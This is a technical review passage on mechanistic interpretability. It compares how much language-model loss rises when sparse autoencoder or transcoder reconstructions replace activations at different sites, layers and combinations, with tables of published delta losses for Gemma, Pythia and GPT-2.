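# How spliced-in loss varies across layers, sites and stacks of sparse autoencoders

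## What is measured when a dictionary is spliced into a model?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computations a trained network performs, hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as text about pets or a question that opens with "Which". The reconstruction is inexact, and the missing part may be noise or something the model relies on. To find out, researchers can replace the original activation with the reconstruction as the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The result depends a great deal on where they make the replacement and how many they make at once. The word "dictionary" covers both trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are closely related networks that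 replace part of the model's computation.

### The transformer block and its three sites

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token and then passes through a stack of blocks: 26 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and 42 in Gemma 2 9B. A block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position by itself. Neither one overwrites the stream; each computes a vector and adds it. If $e$ is the embedding, and $a_j$ and $m_j$ are the attention and MLP outputs of block $j$, the stream after block $\ell$ is a running sum:

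$$r_\ell = e + \sum_{j=0}^{\ell} (a_j + m_j)$$

Papers usually count blocks from zero, so "layer 12" is the thirteenth block.

A dictionary can be spliced in at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. Residual-stream splices tend to increase the loss the most because they replace the whole sum of outputs so far, while a splice at either of the other sites replaces only one term of it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained dictionaries at all three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept the same sites for the Gemma 3 models.

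"Attention output" can mean the vector before or after the output projection, a matrix $W_O$. Attention runs in several parallel heads, each of which produces a short vector. The sublayer joins these vectors end to end, and $W_O$ maps the result towards the stream. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their dictionaries on the joined vector, before $W_O$. Each segment of a learned direction then corresponds to a known head, so one can estimate how strongly each head writes a given feature. Since $W_O$ is linear, they expected to find the same features on either side of it. But the choice affects error figures, because $W_O$ stretches some errors and shrinks others. A reconstruction error measured before the projection is therefore not directly comparable with one from an MLP output.

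### What a dictionary computes

Given an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x}(f) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The $M$ entries of $f(x)$ are the latents, and each one weights a learned direction, which is a column of $W_{dec}$. $M$ is much larger than $n$. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 latents, for example, while the 2B model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The activation function $\sigma$ keeps $f(x)$ sparse by setting most latents to zero. TopK, for instance, keeps only the $k$ largest, while JumpReLU zeroes each latent that falls below that latent's learned threshold.

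L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The other basic quantity is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always output the mean would score 1. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page of measurements on one Gemma Scope dictionary for the residual stream at layer 12, lists an L0 of about 80 and an explained variance of 0.75, hence an FVU of 0.25.

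Losing a quarter of the variance is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions worsen, because FVU counts squared error equally in every direction, whether or not later layers use that direction. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that TopK dictionaries damaged GPT-2 small's predictions less than dictionaries with other activation functions did at the same L0 and squared error.

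Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP's computation.

### Delta loss and loss recovered

To splice a dictionary in, one runs the model up to the chosen site, swaps the activation $x$ for $\hat{x}(f(x))$, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has a convenient notation for the result. $CE(\varphi)$ is the model's average cross-entropy loss when a function $\varphi$ acts on the activation at that site, and $\mathrm{Id}$ is the function that leaves the activation alone. Delta loss is then

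$$\Delta = CE(\hat{x} \circ f) - CE(\mathrm{Id})$$

Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. For the layer-12 dictionary above, Neuronpedia lists a loss of 2.94 nats without the splice and 3.05 with it. The delta loss is 0.11 nats, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls by about 10%.

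Many papers report a percentage instead. Loss recovered compares the splice with an ablation, in which the experimenter wipes out the site altogether, usually by setting the activation to zero. Writing $\zeta$ for the function that does this,

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x} \circ f) - CE(\mathrm{Id})}{CE(\zeta) - CE(\mathrm{Id})}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an all-zero one scores 0%. The numerator is the delta loss. The denominator is the increase in loss when the site's activations are set to zero, which does not depend on the dictionary and varies enormously from site to site.

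A dictionary with a delta loss of 0.05 nats recovers 50% of the loss if ablating its site raises the loss by 0.1 nats, but 99% if ablating the site raises it by 5 nats. The model's predictions worsen by the same amount in both cases. Real residual-stream figures are closer to the second case, where the large ablation loss makes the percentage high. In the Neuronpedia example, ablating layer 12 raises the loss from 2.94 to 12.44 nats, so the dictionary recovers 99%. A far worse dictionary at that site, with a delta loss of 0.95 nats, would still recover 90%, even though that delta loss is enough to cut the typical probability of the correct token by about 60%.

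Kissane and colleagues used loss recovered for consistency with earlier work, but warned that it makes dictionaries at different sites hard to compare and recommended recording the raw losses as well. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that dictionary spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained on 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer this compute equivalent as a measure because it is hard to judge from a raw delta loss how bad the damage is in absolute terms.

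The score also depends on the choice of ablation. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activation with a batch mean, on the grounds that a zero vector is so unlike the model's normal activations that it exaggerates how much ablation raises the loss. The mean retains some of the structure that activations share, so it is a harder baseline to beat. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses zeros. Both papers report "CE recovered", but their percentages are not directly comparable. Delta loss is a good choice for comparisons across sites because it needs no ablation baseline, and Lieberum and colleagues use it as their primary measure.

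### Splicing in several dictionaries at once

For a set $S$ of sites, delta loss is the loss with dictionaries in place at all of them minus the loss of the unmodified model. This definition leaves open which activations the later dictionaries read. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) distinguish two modes in *ReSAE*.

Sequential replacement uses one forward pass. The first dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations at its site, the model continues from there, and the second dictionary encodes the resulting activations at its own site. These already include the effects of the first dictionary's error, and may differ from the clean activations the second dictionary was trained on. In teacher-forced replacement, the experimenter first runs the unmodified model and records its activations. During the spliced run, each dictionary encodes the clean activations recorded at its site,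 so earlier splices don't affect its input.

The two modes can give very different results. Poduval and colleagues tested sets of four to seven residual-stream layers in Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of their own design that encode only what a linear map from the previous selected layer fails to predict. The delta loss was between 0.026 and 0.058 nats with teacher forcing and between 0.743 and 1.093 nats with sequential replacement, at least twelve times as much. Sequential replacement is the relevant test for running a model on several dictionaries together, and using enough dictionaries this way can ruin the model's performance.

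Under teacher forcing, a joint splice of ordinary residual-stream dictionaries has the same delta loss as its last member spliced alone, provided that the last dictionary replaces the stream at every position. That dictionary overwrites the earlier reconstructions with its own reconstruction of the clean activation, and later blocks receive only that reconstruction. The dictionaries in *ReSAE* are a partial exception, because each layer's reconstruction builds on the previous one and so carries its errors forward. At MLP and attention sites, each reconstruction is added to the stream, so its error remains there. A low teacher-forced delta loss for the residual stream is therefore weak evidence that the dictionaries work well together.

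### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference in delta loss or FVU between two layers may come from the layers themselves or from differences between the dictionaries trained on them, most obviously in L0 and width. Delisle and Tan measured a range of published dictionaries, including several for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. With about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 38, FVU was 0.226 at layer 6 and 0.290 at layer 22, so the later layer seems harder to reconstruct. But a layer-22 dictionary with four times as many latents and an L0 of 64 had an FVU of 0.207, so the later layer seems easier if this dictionary is compared with the smaller one at layer 6.

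Matching L0 removes the most obvious part of the problem, but equal L0 may not be a fair comparison between sites. Kissane and colleagues point out that the residual stream probably carries more features than an attention head, and larger models more than small ones. Lieberum and colleagues address this by training dictionaries at many sparsity levels and plotting delta loss against L0, which lets readers compare whole curves. Width has to match as well, since a wider dictionary reconstructs better at the same L0 regardless of layer. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent and reveal nothing about the model.

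The number of training tokens often changes along with width, which makes it easy to overlook. Gemma Scope trained its 16,000-latent dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, its million-latent ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the number of tokens a dictionary needs to converge grows roughly as the 0.6 power of its width, so a fixed budget leaves wide dictionaries further from convergence than narrow ones. Training amounts differ far more between papers. Delisle and Tan collected 5 million activations for most of their dictionaries, while Poduval and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens.

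The evaluation text matters for a similar reason. Across subsets of the Pile, a large text collection, Lieberum and colleagues found the lowest delta loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the highest on the multilingual Europarl, which they attributed to training their dictionaries mostly on English text. Sequence length also matters. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error starts near zero and climbs over the first few tokens, so dictionaries score better on short passages. The model should also have learned to predict the kind of text being used. When the same team ran an instruction-tuned Gemma on users' prompts, which such models do not learn to predict, splicing in a dictionary sometimes *lowered* the loss.

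The first token needs its own rule because many models put enormous values into a few coordinates there. In the middle of GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance of the activations, but only 4% when the first position is left out. A dictionary can have a tiny FVU just by reproducing that direction almost exactly. In that case, if the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the FVU of everything else is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported figure. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The share can also change with depth, from 94% at layer 3 of Pythia-1.4B to 11% at the final layer, which makes raw FVU an unreliable way to compare those layers. Leaving out the first position does not always solve the problem, since in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays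 at 99.7%.

Delta loss has the same problem. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 dictionary without the extreme activations and spliced it in at all positions, the model's loss was 5.32 nats, against 4.11 with a dictionary trained on everything. The two dictionaries reconstructed ordinary tokens almost equally well, with FVUs of 0.093 and 0.094. The gap of 1.2 nats thus came from the few positions with activations of a kind the first dictionary was not trained on. Interpreting a delta loss requires knowing whether the splice overwrites the first position and whether the average loss includes that position. Lieberum and colleagues mask special tokens out of the average, but this addresses only the second point, because a bad reconstruction at the first position can still disturb every later token that attends to it.

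## Why does replacing the residual stream cost more than replacing one sublayer?

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, a residual-stream dictionary raises the loss more than an MLP or attention dictionary does at the same L0, although all three leave about the same fraction of variance unexplained. The main reason is probably that the stream usually has far more variance than any one sublayer's output, so the same unexplained fraction is a much larger absolute error. But error size doesn't seem to account for everything. Where exact losses are available, the gap between the stream and an MLP is often smaller than a simple estimate from error size suggests.

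### The measured gap

Lieberum and colleagues compared the three sites at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At each layer, all three sites have dictionaries of the same two widths: 16,384 and 65,536 latents for 2B, and 16,384 and 131,072 for 9B. Dictionaries of equal width received equal amounts of training. The team spliced in one dictionary at a time and measured the loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream, while FVU was roughly comparable across sites. They present these results as curves, but for a sense of scale, the layer-12 residual dictionary on Neuronpedia has a delta loss of 0.11 nats.

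Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard length, to each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The MLP dictionaries reconstruct the output after this step, but the attention dictionaries reconstruct the vector earlier, before the output projection and RMSNorm. If an attention reconstruction points in the right direction but is too short, RMSNorm restores its length and the error does no harm. At the MLP site, the same error is added to the stream uncorrected.

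Exact numbers are available only for an earlier set of dictionaries. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* lists the loss with and without each splice for all three sites, in four layers of Gemma-7B and five of Pythia-2.8B. The table below gives delta losses calculated from those figures, with L0 in brackets. All twelve dictionaries have 131,072 latents, and L0 values within each row are as close as the published dictionaries allow.

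| Model and layer | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output | Residual ÷ MLP | Residual ÷ attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 6 | 0.0309 (46) | 0.0254 (45) | 0.0211 (39) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 13 | 0.1057 (32) | 0.0107 (36) | 0.0051 (28) | 10 | 21 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20 | 0.2349 (29) | 0.0157 (33) | 0.0027 (40) | 15 | 87 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16 | 0.1899 (46) | 0.0079 (51) | 0.0044 (39) | 24 | 43 |

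Replacing the residual stream raises loss the most in every row, but the ratio varies widely. At layer 6 of Gemma-7B, splicing at any of the three sites raises loss by nearly the same amount. At layer 20, the residual splice raises it 15 times as much as the MLP splice and almost 90 times as much as the attention splice, even though the residual dictionary ranks first there on loss recovered, with 98.6% against 91.0% for attention and 89.2% for the MLP. The Pythia ratios may be somewhat too high, because only 38% of the latents in the Pythia residual dictionary ever became active, compared with 99% in the MLP dictionary.

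The residual stream probably carries more features than one sublayer's output, so comparing their dictionaries at equal L0 may be unfair. Giving the residual dictionary more active latents narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a residual dictionary with an L0 of 123 has a delta loss of 0.071 nats. That is still 4.5 times the delta loss of the MLP dictionary, which uses about a quarter as many active latents.

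*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) covered the same three sites at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents and 8 billion training tokens per dictionary. It mainly compared activation functions, and JumpReLU matched or beat the alternatives at each site. It also included an automated interpretability test, in which a language model writes an explanation of a latent from examples and then uses it to predict how strongly the latent responds to each token. The attention dictionaries seemed to do worst on this test. A low delta loss at the attention site therefore doesn't show that the dictionary is better than a residual one. Larger relative errors there may just have less effect on the model's loss.

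McDougall and colleagues report that residual dictionaries for Gemma 3 also have higher delta loss but roughly comparable FVU. However, the plot they cite covers only residual dictionaries on the 1B model, so their paper is weak evidence about how large the gap is in Gemma 3 or how it changes with model size.

### How error size affects the loss

Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that replacing the residual stream raises loss more because the stream is a bottleneck. Later layers receive everything from earlier layers through it, whereas a single sublayer typically contributes only a small fraction of the stream's contents, so even a large relative error in that contribution is a small error in the stream. They point out that in ablations, too, replacing the stream with its mean does far more damage than replacing one layer's output with its mean.

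An MLP error passes through the same bottleneck, because the block adds the MLP's output to the stream. If a dictionary gets that output wrong by some vector $e$, the stream is also wrong by exactly $e$. A residual dictionary at the end of the same block changes the stream by its own error, and the rest of the model is identical in both cases, so two equal errors would do equal damage. Any difference in delta loss must therefore come from the errors' size, their direction and how they vary with the text.

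A standard expansion makes this more precise. Let $e$ be the reconstruction minus the true activation. For small errors,

$$\Delta \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, g \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} H e \,\right]$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss.

The first term averages to zero if the model's predicted probabilities are correct for the text. The error depends only on the tokens so far, while the gradient also depends on which token comes next. If $p_y$ is the probability of next token $y$, the average gradient over the possible next tokens is

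$$\sum_y p_y \nabla(-\ln p_y) = -\nabla \sum_y p_y = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The same argument works for the losses at later positions.

When the model's probabilities are wrong for the text, the first term can be negative, and a splice can then improve the predictions. This happened at the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B, where splicing in one dictionary lowered the loss from 2.54 to 2.43 nats. The dictionary's L0 rounded to 0.0, so it supplied little more than a constant vector. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* attributes this to a mismatch between the dictionaries' training text and Gemma's own pretraining data. Even replacing the output with its mean lowered the loss there. The smallest delta losses in the table, such as 0.003 nats, could therefore reflect a larger harm partly cancelled by an accidental benefit.

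The second term grows with the square of the error's length. Let $V$ be the variance of the activations at a site, so that the mean squared error is $\mathrm{FVU} \cdot V$. Let $h$ be the average curvature along the directions in which the dictionary errs, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\top}He]/\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2$. If the first term is negligible, then

$$\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, h \cdot \mathrm{FVU} \cdot V$$

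and the ratio between the residual stream ($R$) and the MLP output ($M$) of the same block is

$$\frac{\Delta_R}{\Delta_M} \approx \frac{h_R}{h_M} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_R}{\mathrm{FVU}_M} \cdot \frac{V_R}{V_M}$$

Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100, the MLP output has a variance of 1, and both dictionaries have an FVU of 0.2. The mean squared errors are then 20 and 0.2. The MLP dictionary adds 1% as much squared error to the stream, and its typical error is a tenth as long. If the loss has the same curvature along both errors and the residual splice raises it by 0.2 nats, the MLP splice would raise it by 0.002 nats.

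This scheme fits attention outputs less well, because the output projection and, in Gemma 2, the normalisation alter their errors before they reach the stream. In the Gemma models, the MLP in the same block also takes the result as input, so an attention error can affect one more sublayer than an error in that MLP's output.

### Is the gap as large as error size implies?

The Gated paper reports neither variances nor FVUs, so it allows only a crude estimate, not an exact test. After block $\ell$, counting from zero, the stream is the sum of the embedding and $\ell + 1$ outputs from each kind of sublayer, which makes $2\ell + 3$ terms. If all the terms were uncorrelated and had the same variance, the stream would have $2\ell + 3$ times the variance of each term. With equal FVU and curvature, this is also the predicted ratio of delta losses.

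For layers 6, 13 and 20 of Gemma-7B, the estimated ratios are 15, 29 and 43, while the measured ratios between the residual stream and the MLP are 1.2, 10 and 15. For layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, the estimate is 35 and the measured ratio is 24. Splicing into the MLP therefore raises the loss more, relative to splicing into the residual stream, than the estimate predicts. Attention in Gemma-7B is less consistent, with a measured ratio well below the estimate at layer 6 and about twice the estimate at layer 20. Real sublayer outputs differ in size and are correlated, which could explain a factor of two in either direction, but the shortfall at layer 6 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

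The residual dictionary at layer 6 may have a much lower FVU than the MLP dictionary, which would shrink the ratio. The finding that FVU is about equal across sites comes from the middle of a different model, and may not hold this early. The ratio would also shrink if the layer-6 MLP output were nearly as large as the stream, but that's unlikely. Setting that output to zero raises the loss by 0.23 nats, while zeroing the stream raises it by 13.6.

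At layers 13 and 20, a difference in curvature is a plausible explanation. Some of the stream's variance may be of little use to the remaining layers, for instance because an earlier layer wrote information that other layers have already used. Errors that a residual dictionary makes in those directions would barely raise the loss. By contrast, any use the model makes of a sublayer's fresh output is still to come. The average error in that output would then raise the loss more than an error of the same length in the stream, so $h_M$ would be larger than $h_R$. The expansion could also be breaking down, since it holds only for small errors. Once the error is as large as those of some residual dictionaries, the loss may grow more slowly than the square of the error. The published losses aren't enough to distinguish between these two explanations, but measuring the errors' lengths and the curvature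 along them would help.

In the last layer of Gemma-7B, the MLP's contribution is not small. Zeroing the stream there gives a loss of 12.45 nats, the same as a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Zeroing only the MLP output gives 26.1 nats. Without its last MLP, the model makes confident and badly wrong predictions, so this MLP must be making a large correction to the stream. The gap between sites is also fairly modest in this layer. Splicing in a residual dictionary with an L0 of 54 adds 0.97 nats, 4.4 times the 0.22 nats added by an MLP dictionary with an L0 of 59. This fits the bottleneck account, but the dictionaries were poor, with only about 4% of the MLP dictionary's latents and a third of the residual dictionary's ever becoming active.

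Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide more direct evidence that direction matters at the MLP site in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They replaced the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B with pruned versions that keep only the most active neurons on each token. They measured the effect on the model's output with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the original ones. Pruning alone gave a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. Training a linear map to correct the pruned output brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, although the FVU remained substantially higher.

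In terms of the expansion, the corrected neurons make larger errors in directions with less curvature. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction's training objective included KL divergence, whereas a transcoder's standard objective is only to reconstruct the MLP output. Even so, it shows that $h$ can differ a lot between two replacements for the same MLP, so there is little reason to expect $h$ to be equal for an MLP output and the whole stream.

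### MLP autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder on the MLP output and a transcoder for the same MLP both estimate that output, so their errors enter the residual stream at the same place. Comparing them avoids the problem of sites with different variances. One might expect the autoencoder to do better, since it receives the actual output as input, while the transcoder has to approximate the MLP's computation with one linear layer and a simple activation function.

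In the first comparison, by contrast, transcoders raised GPT-2 small's loss less than autoencoders did at a given L0. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), trained transcoders and autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, each with 32 times as many latents as the model has dimensions. They trained the autoencoders on MLP outputs so that both kinds of dictionary would replace the same activation.

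Lieberum and colleagues found the reverse on Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders for the MLPs increased the loss more than MLP autoencoders did at a fixed L0. They used the same training procedure for both, except that they did not start the transcoder's encoder as the transpose of its decoder or subtract the decoder's bias from the input, because a transcoder's input and output are different vectors.

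They offer four possible explanations. Transcoders may scale less well than autoencoders to larger models or to newer architectures. Unlike GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of its input. A transcoder latent applies a threshold to a single linear function, which seems a poor match for a product. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a strongly active gated neuron responds to roughly one direction, and that latents closely matching single neurons make up about half of transcoder activations in late layers. Gating may therefore be a problem mainly for weaker activations.

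The second explanation is that JumpReLU helps autoencoders more than it helps transcoders. A third is a mistake in either Gemma Scope's transcoder code or the earlier paper's autoencoder code. Finally, other changes in training practice may have improved autoencoders more than transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate of $2 \cdot 10^{-5}$ and the basic loss functions, and they took no measures against dead latents, which almost never activate and so waste capacity. Later work on autoencoders usually takes such measures. If many of the GPT-2 autoencoders' latents were dead, the original result could be due more to weak autoencoders than to strong transcoders.

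An experiment that needs fairly little compute could distinguish between some of these explanations. If someone trained transcoders and autoencoders on GPT-2 small with the Gemma Scope procedure and the transcoders still did better, the cause would probably be model size or architecture. If the autoencoders did better, the cause would more likely be training methods or an error in the earlier code.

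Newer transcoders often have an extra component that complicates the comparison. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for Gemma 3 with and without a skip connection, a learned matrix $W_{skip}$ that carries the MLP's input $x$ directly to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The matrix handles the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the latents can model the rest. Adding it improved FVU at a given L0. However, L0 counts only the latents and leaves out the skip connection, a dense path that acts on every token. A better FVU also may not lower the loss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a learned skip connection to their pruned neurons, FVU improved but KL divergence did not.

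## How does the loss from a residual-stream dictionary change with depth?

In most models with published results for several layers, a residual-stream dictionary raises the loss more at late layers than at early ones. The rise isn't always steady. In one set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, delta loss barely changes through the middle of the model, and in Qwen3-1.7B dictionaries at a few layers near the start raise the loss more than those at neighboring layers. FVU follows a different pattern, so it is a poor guide to which layers' dictionaries raise the loss most. Part of the reason for the rise is probably that late activations hold more features than a fixed L0 can represent. But this can't fully explain it, because in GPT-2's last layers the loss keeps rising while the reconstruction improves.

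### GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries throughout GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks, and spliced them in one at a time. The loss and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions both got worse at each successive layer. Their normalised reconstruction error, a version of FVU, rose through most of the model but fell over the last two layers.

Later dictionaries have a higher delta loss but do better on some other measures. Among dictionaries with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token, those at later layers were better at recovering features that the team had chosen in advance, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and changing one of their latents affected fewer of the model's output predictions. Latents at early layers were easier to explain as simple token patterns. In early experiments, dictionaries at the last layer seemed worse than those at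 layer 8, so the team used layer 8 for its main GPT-2 experiments.

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) lists exact losses for a different set of 12 dictionaries, each with about 25,000 latents and trained on 300 million tokens. The table below gives delta losses calculated from these. Bloom rounds the unmodified model's loss to 3.3 nats, so all the delta losses could be off by up to 0.05 in the same direction. The last column shows how much the loss rises per unit of unexplained variance, and it is very uncertain for the first three layers.

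| Layer | L0 | FVU | Delta loss | Delta loss ÷ FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.019 | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.030 | 0.18 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 33 | 0.042 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 44 | 0.051 | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.061 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 57 | 0.069 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 65 | 0.074 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 71 | 0.080 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 54 | 0.089 | 0.22 | 2.5 |
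| 11 | 59 | 0.067 | 0.27 | 4.0 |

Delta loss rises to a small peak at layer 3, stays almost flat from layer 4 to layer 9, and then rises again. FVU improves at layer 11, but delta loss is worst there.

The flat stretch arises partly because Bloom trained all the dictionaries with the same L1 coefficient, which sets the strength of a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that squared error grows with the square of the activations' size, while this penalty grows only in proportion to it. Since activations get larger with depth, the same coefficient discourages active latents less in later layers. L0 more than doubles, from 33 at layer 4 to 71 at layer 9. At a fixed L0, the loss would probably have risen across these layers too, as it did for Gao and colleagues. L0 then drops to 54 at layer 10, which may account for some of the jump in loss there.

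Layers 7 and 11 make a cleaner comparison because their dictionaries have almost the same L0 and FVU, and no dead latents. Yet delta loss is 0.15 nats at layer 7 and 0.27 at layer 11. Allowing for the rounded baseline, the splice at layer 11 raises the loss by between 1.6 and 2.2 times as much as the one at layer 7.

### Other models

Delta loss rises more steeply in Gemma-7B. For the residual dictionaries from the Gated paper, it goes from 0.03 nats at layer 6 to 0.97 at layer 27, the last layer. Some of the increase between layers 6 and 20 comes from comparing against a layer-20 dictionary that uses fewer latents. But even the layer-20 dictionary with an L0 of 123 has more than twice the delta loss of the layer-6 dictionary, which uses far fewer latents. The figure for the last layer may be too high, because most of that dictionary's latents were dead.

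Gemma Scope is better suited to this question because it has dictionaries of the same widths at every layer, each at several values of L0. Lieberum and colleagues plotted delta loss against L0 for roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and described performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout both models. This suggests that delta loss doesn't jump at any depth, though it could still rise gradually. FVU does seem to rise with depth in Gemma 2 2B, since it was higher at layer 22 than at layer 6 for dictionaries of equal width and L0.

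Two studies of the Pythia models show less about depth than their designs suggest. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single dictionary on the residual stream of every layer at once, to follow the same latent through the model. With 32 active latents, the delta loss averaged over layers was between 0.40 and 0.57 nats for five Pythia models, 0.35 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.76 for GPT-2 small and 1.48 for Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 average is more than five times the average of Bloom's 12 delta losses, even though Bloom's average L0 is only about 42. Bloom and Lawson's team used different training methods and text, so one can't build a depth profile by combining layers from different suites.

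*Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups* (Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari, 2024) compares dictionaries trained on each layer of Pythia-160M except the last with dictionaries shared between neighbouring layers. The shared dictionaries did nearly as well, which suggests that neighbouring layers have many features in common. But the paper reports loss recovered, which hides most differences between residual-stream dictionaries. It also uses the same sparsity coefficient everywhere without rescaling the activations, so L0 can drift with depth, as it did for Bloom.

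Both teams left the last layer out of their comparisons of single-layer dictionaries. Ghilardi and colleagues did so because its activations point in very different directions from those of every other layer. Lawson and colleagues argue that the stream there represents only the model's next-token prediction, and no longer any intermediate results. These reasons are sensible, but the last layer is where the GPT-2 and Gemma-7B dictionaries raise the loss most. Widening the multi-layer dictionaries generally lowered delta loss, but not for activations from the last layer.

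*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers all three sites in Qwen3-1.7B, reports a non-monotonic pattern for the residual stream, with layers 2 to 4 harder to replace than the layers before them. The paper suggests, without testing it directly, that the earliest layers encode simple local features, while layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage where features mix more strongly. Its dictionaries are also an exception to the usual ordering of sites, since the attention dictionaries preserved the model's performance less well than the residual ones.

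Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right, seem to behave more like GPT-2. In the two that *DLM-Scope* (2026) covers, LLaDA and Dream, deep layers were more sensitive to a low L0. LLaDA's deep layers also typically needed a larger L0 to reach the same explained variance. Splicing a dictionary into some shallow layers even lowered the loss.

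| Model | Source | Layers | L0 | Delta loss | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gao and colleagues | All 12 | Same at each layer | Plotted | Rises at every layer |
| GPT-2 small | Bloom | All 12 | 12 to 71 | 0.02 to 0.27 | Flat from layer 4 to 9, highest at 11 |
| Gemma-7B | Gated paper | 6, 13, 20, 27 | 46, 32, 29, 54 | 0.03, 0.11, 0.23, 0.97 | Rises throughout |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Lieberum and colleagues | Evenly spaced | Several per layer | Plotted | Varies smoothly |
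| Qwen3-1.7B | *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Layer by layer | Several per layer | Plotted | Harder at layers 2 to 4 |
| LLaDA | *DLM-Scope* | A selection | Several per layer | Plotted | Negative at some shallow layers, larger at deep ones when L0 is low |

In these profiles, the loss rises steadily with depth, except for the flat stretch in Bloom's results and the difficult layers near the start of GPT-2 and Qwen. None of the profiles has a clear peak in the middle of the model.

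### Why reconstruction error ranks layers differently

Reconstruction error is a good guide to the loss within one layer. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and changed only dictionary width, delta loss followed a clean power law in the error. But they found no clear relation between error and delta loss across the layers of GPT-2.

The approximation from the previous section helps to explain this. For layer $\ell$ it reads

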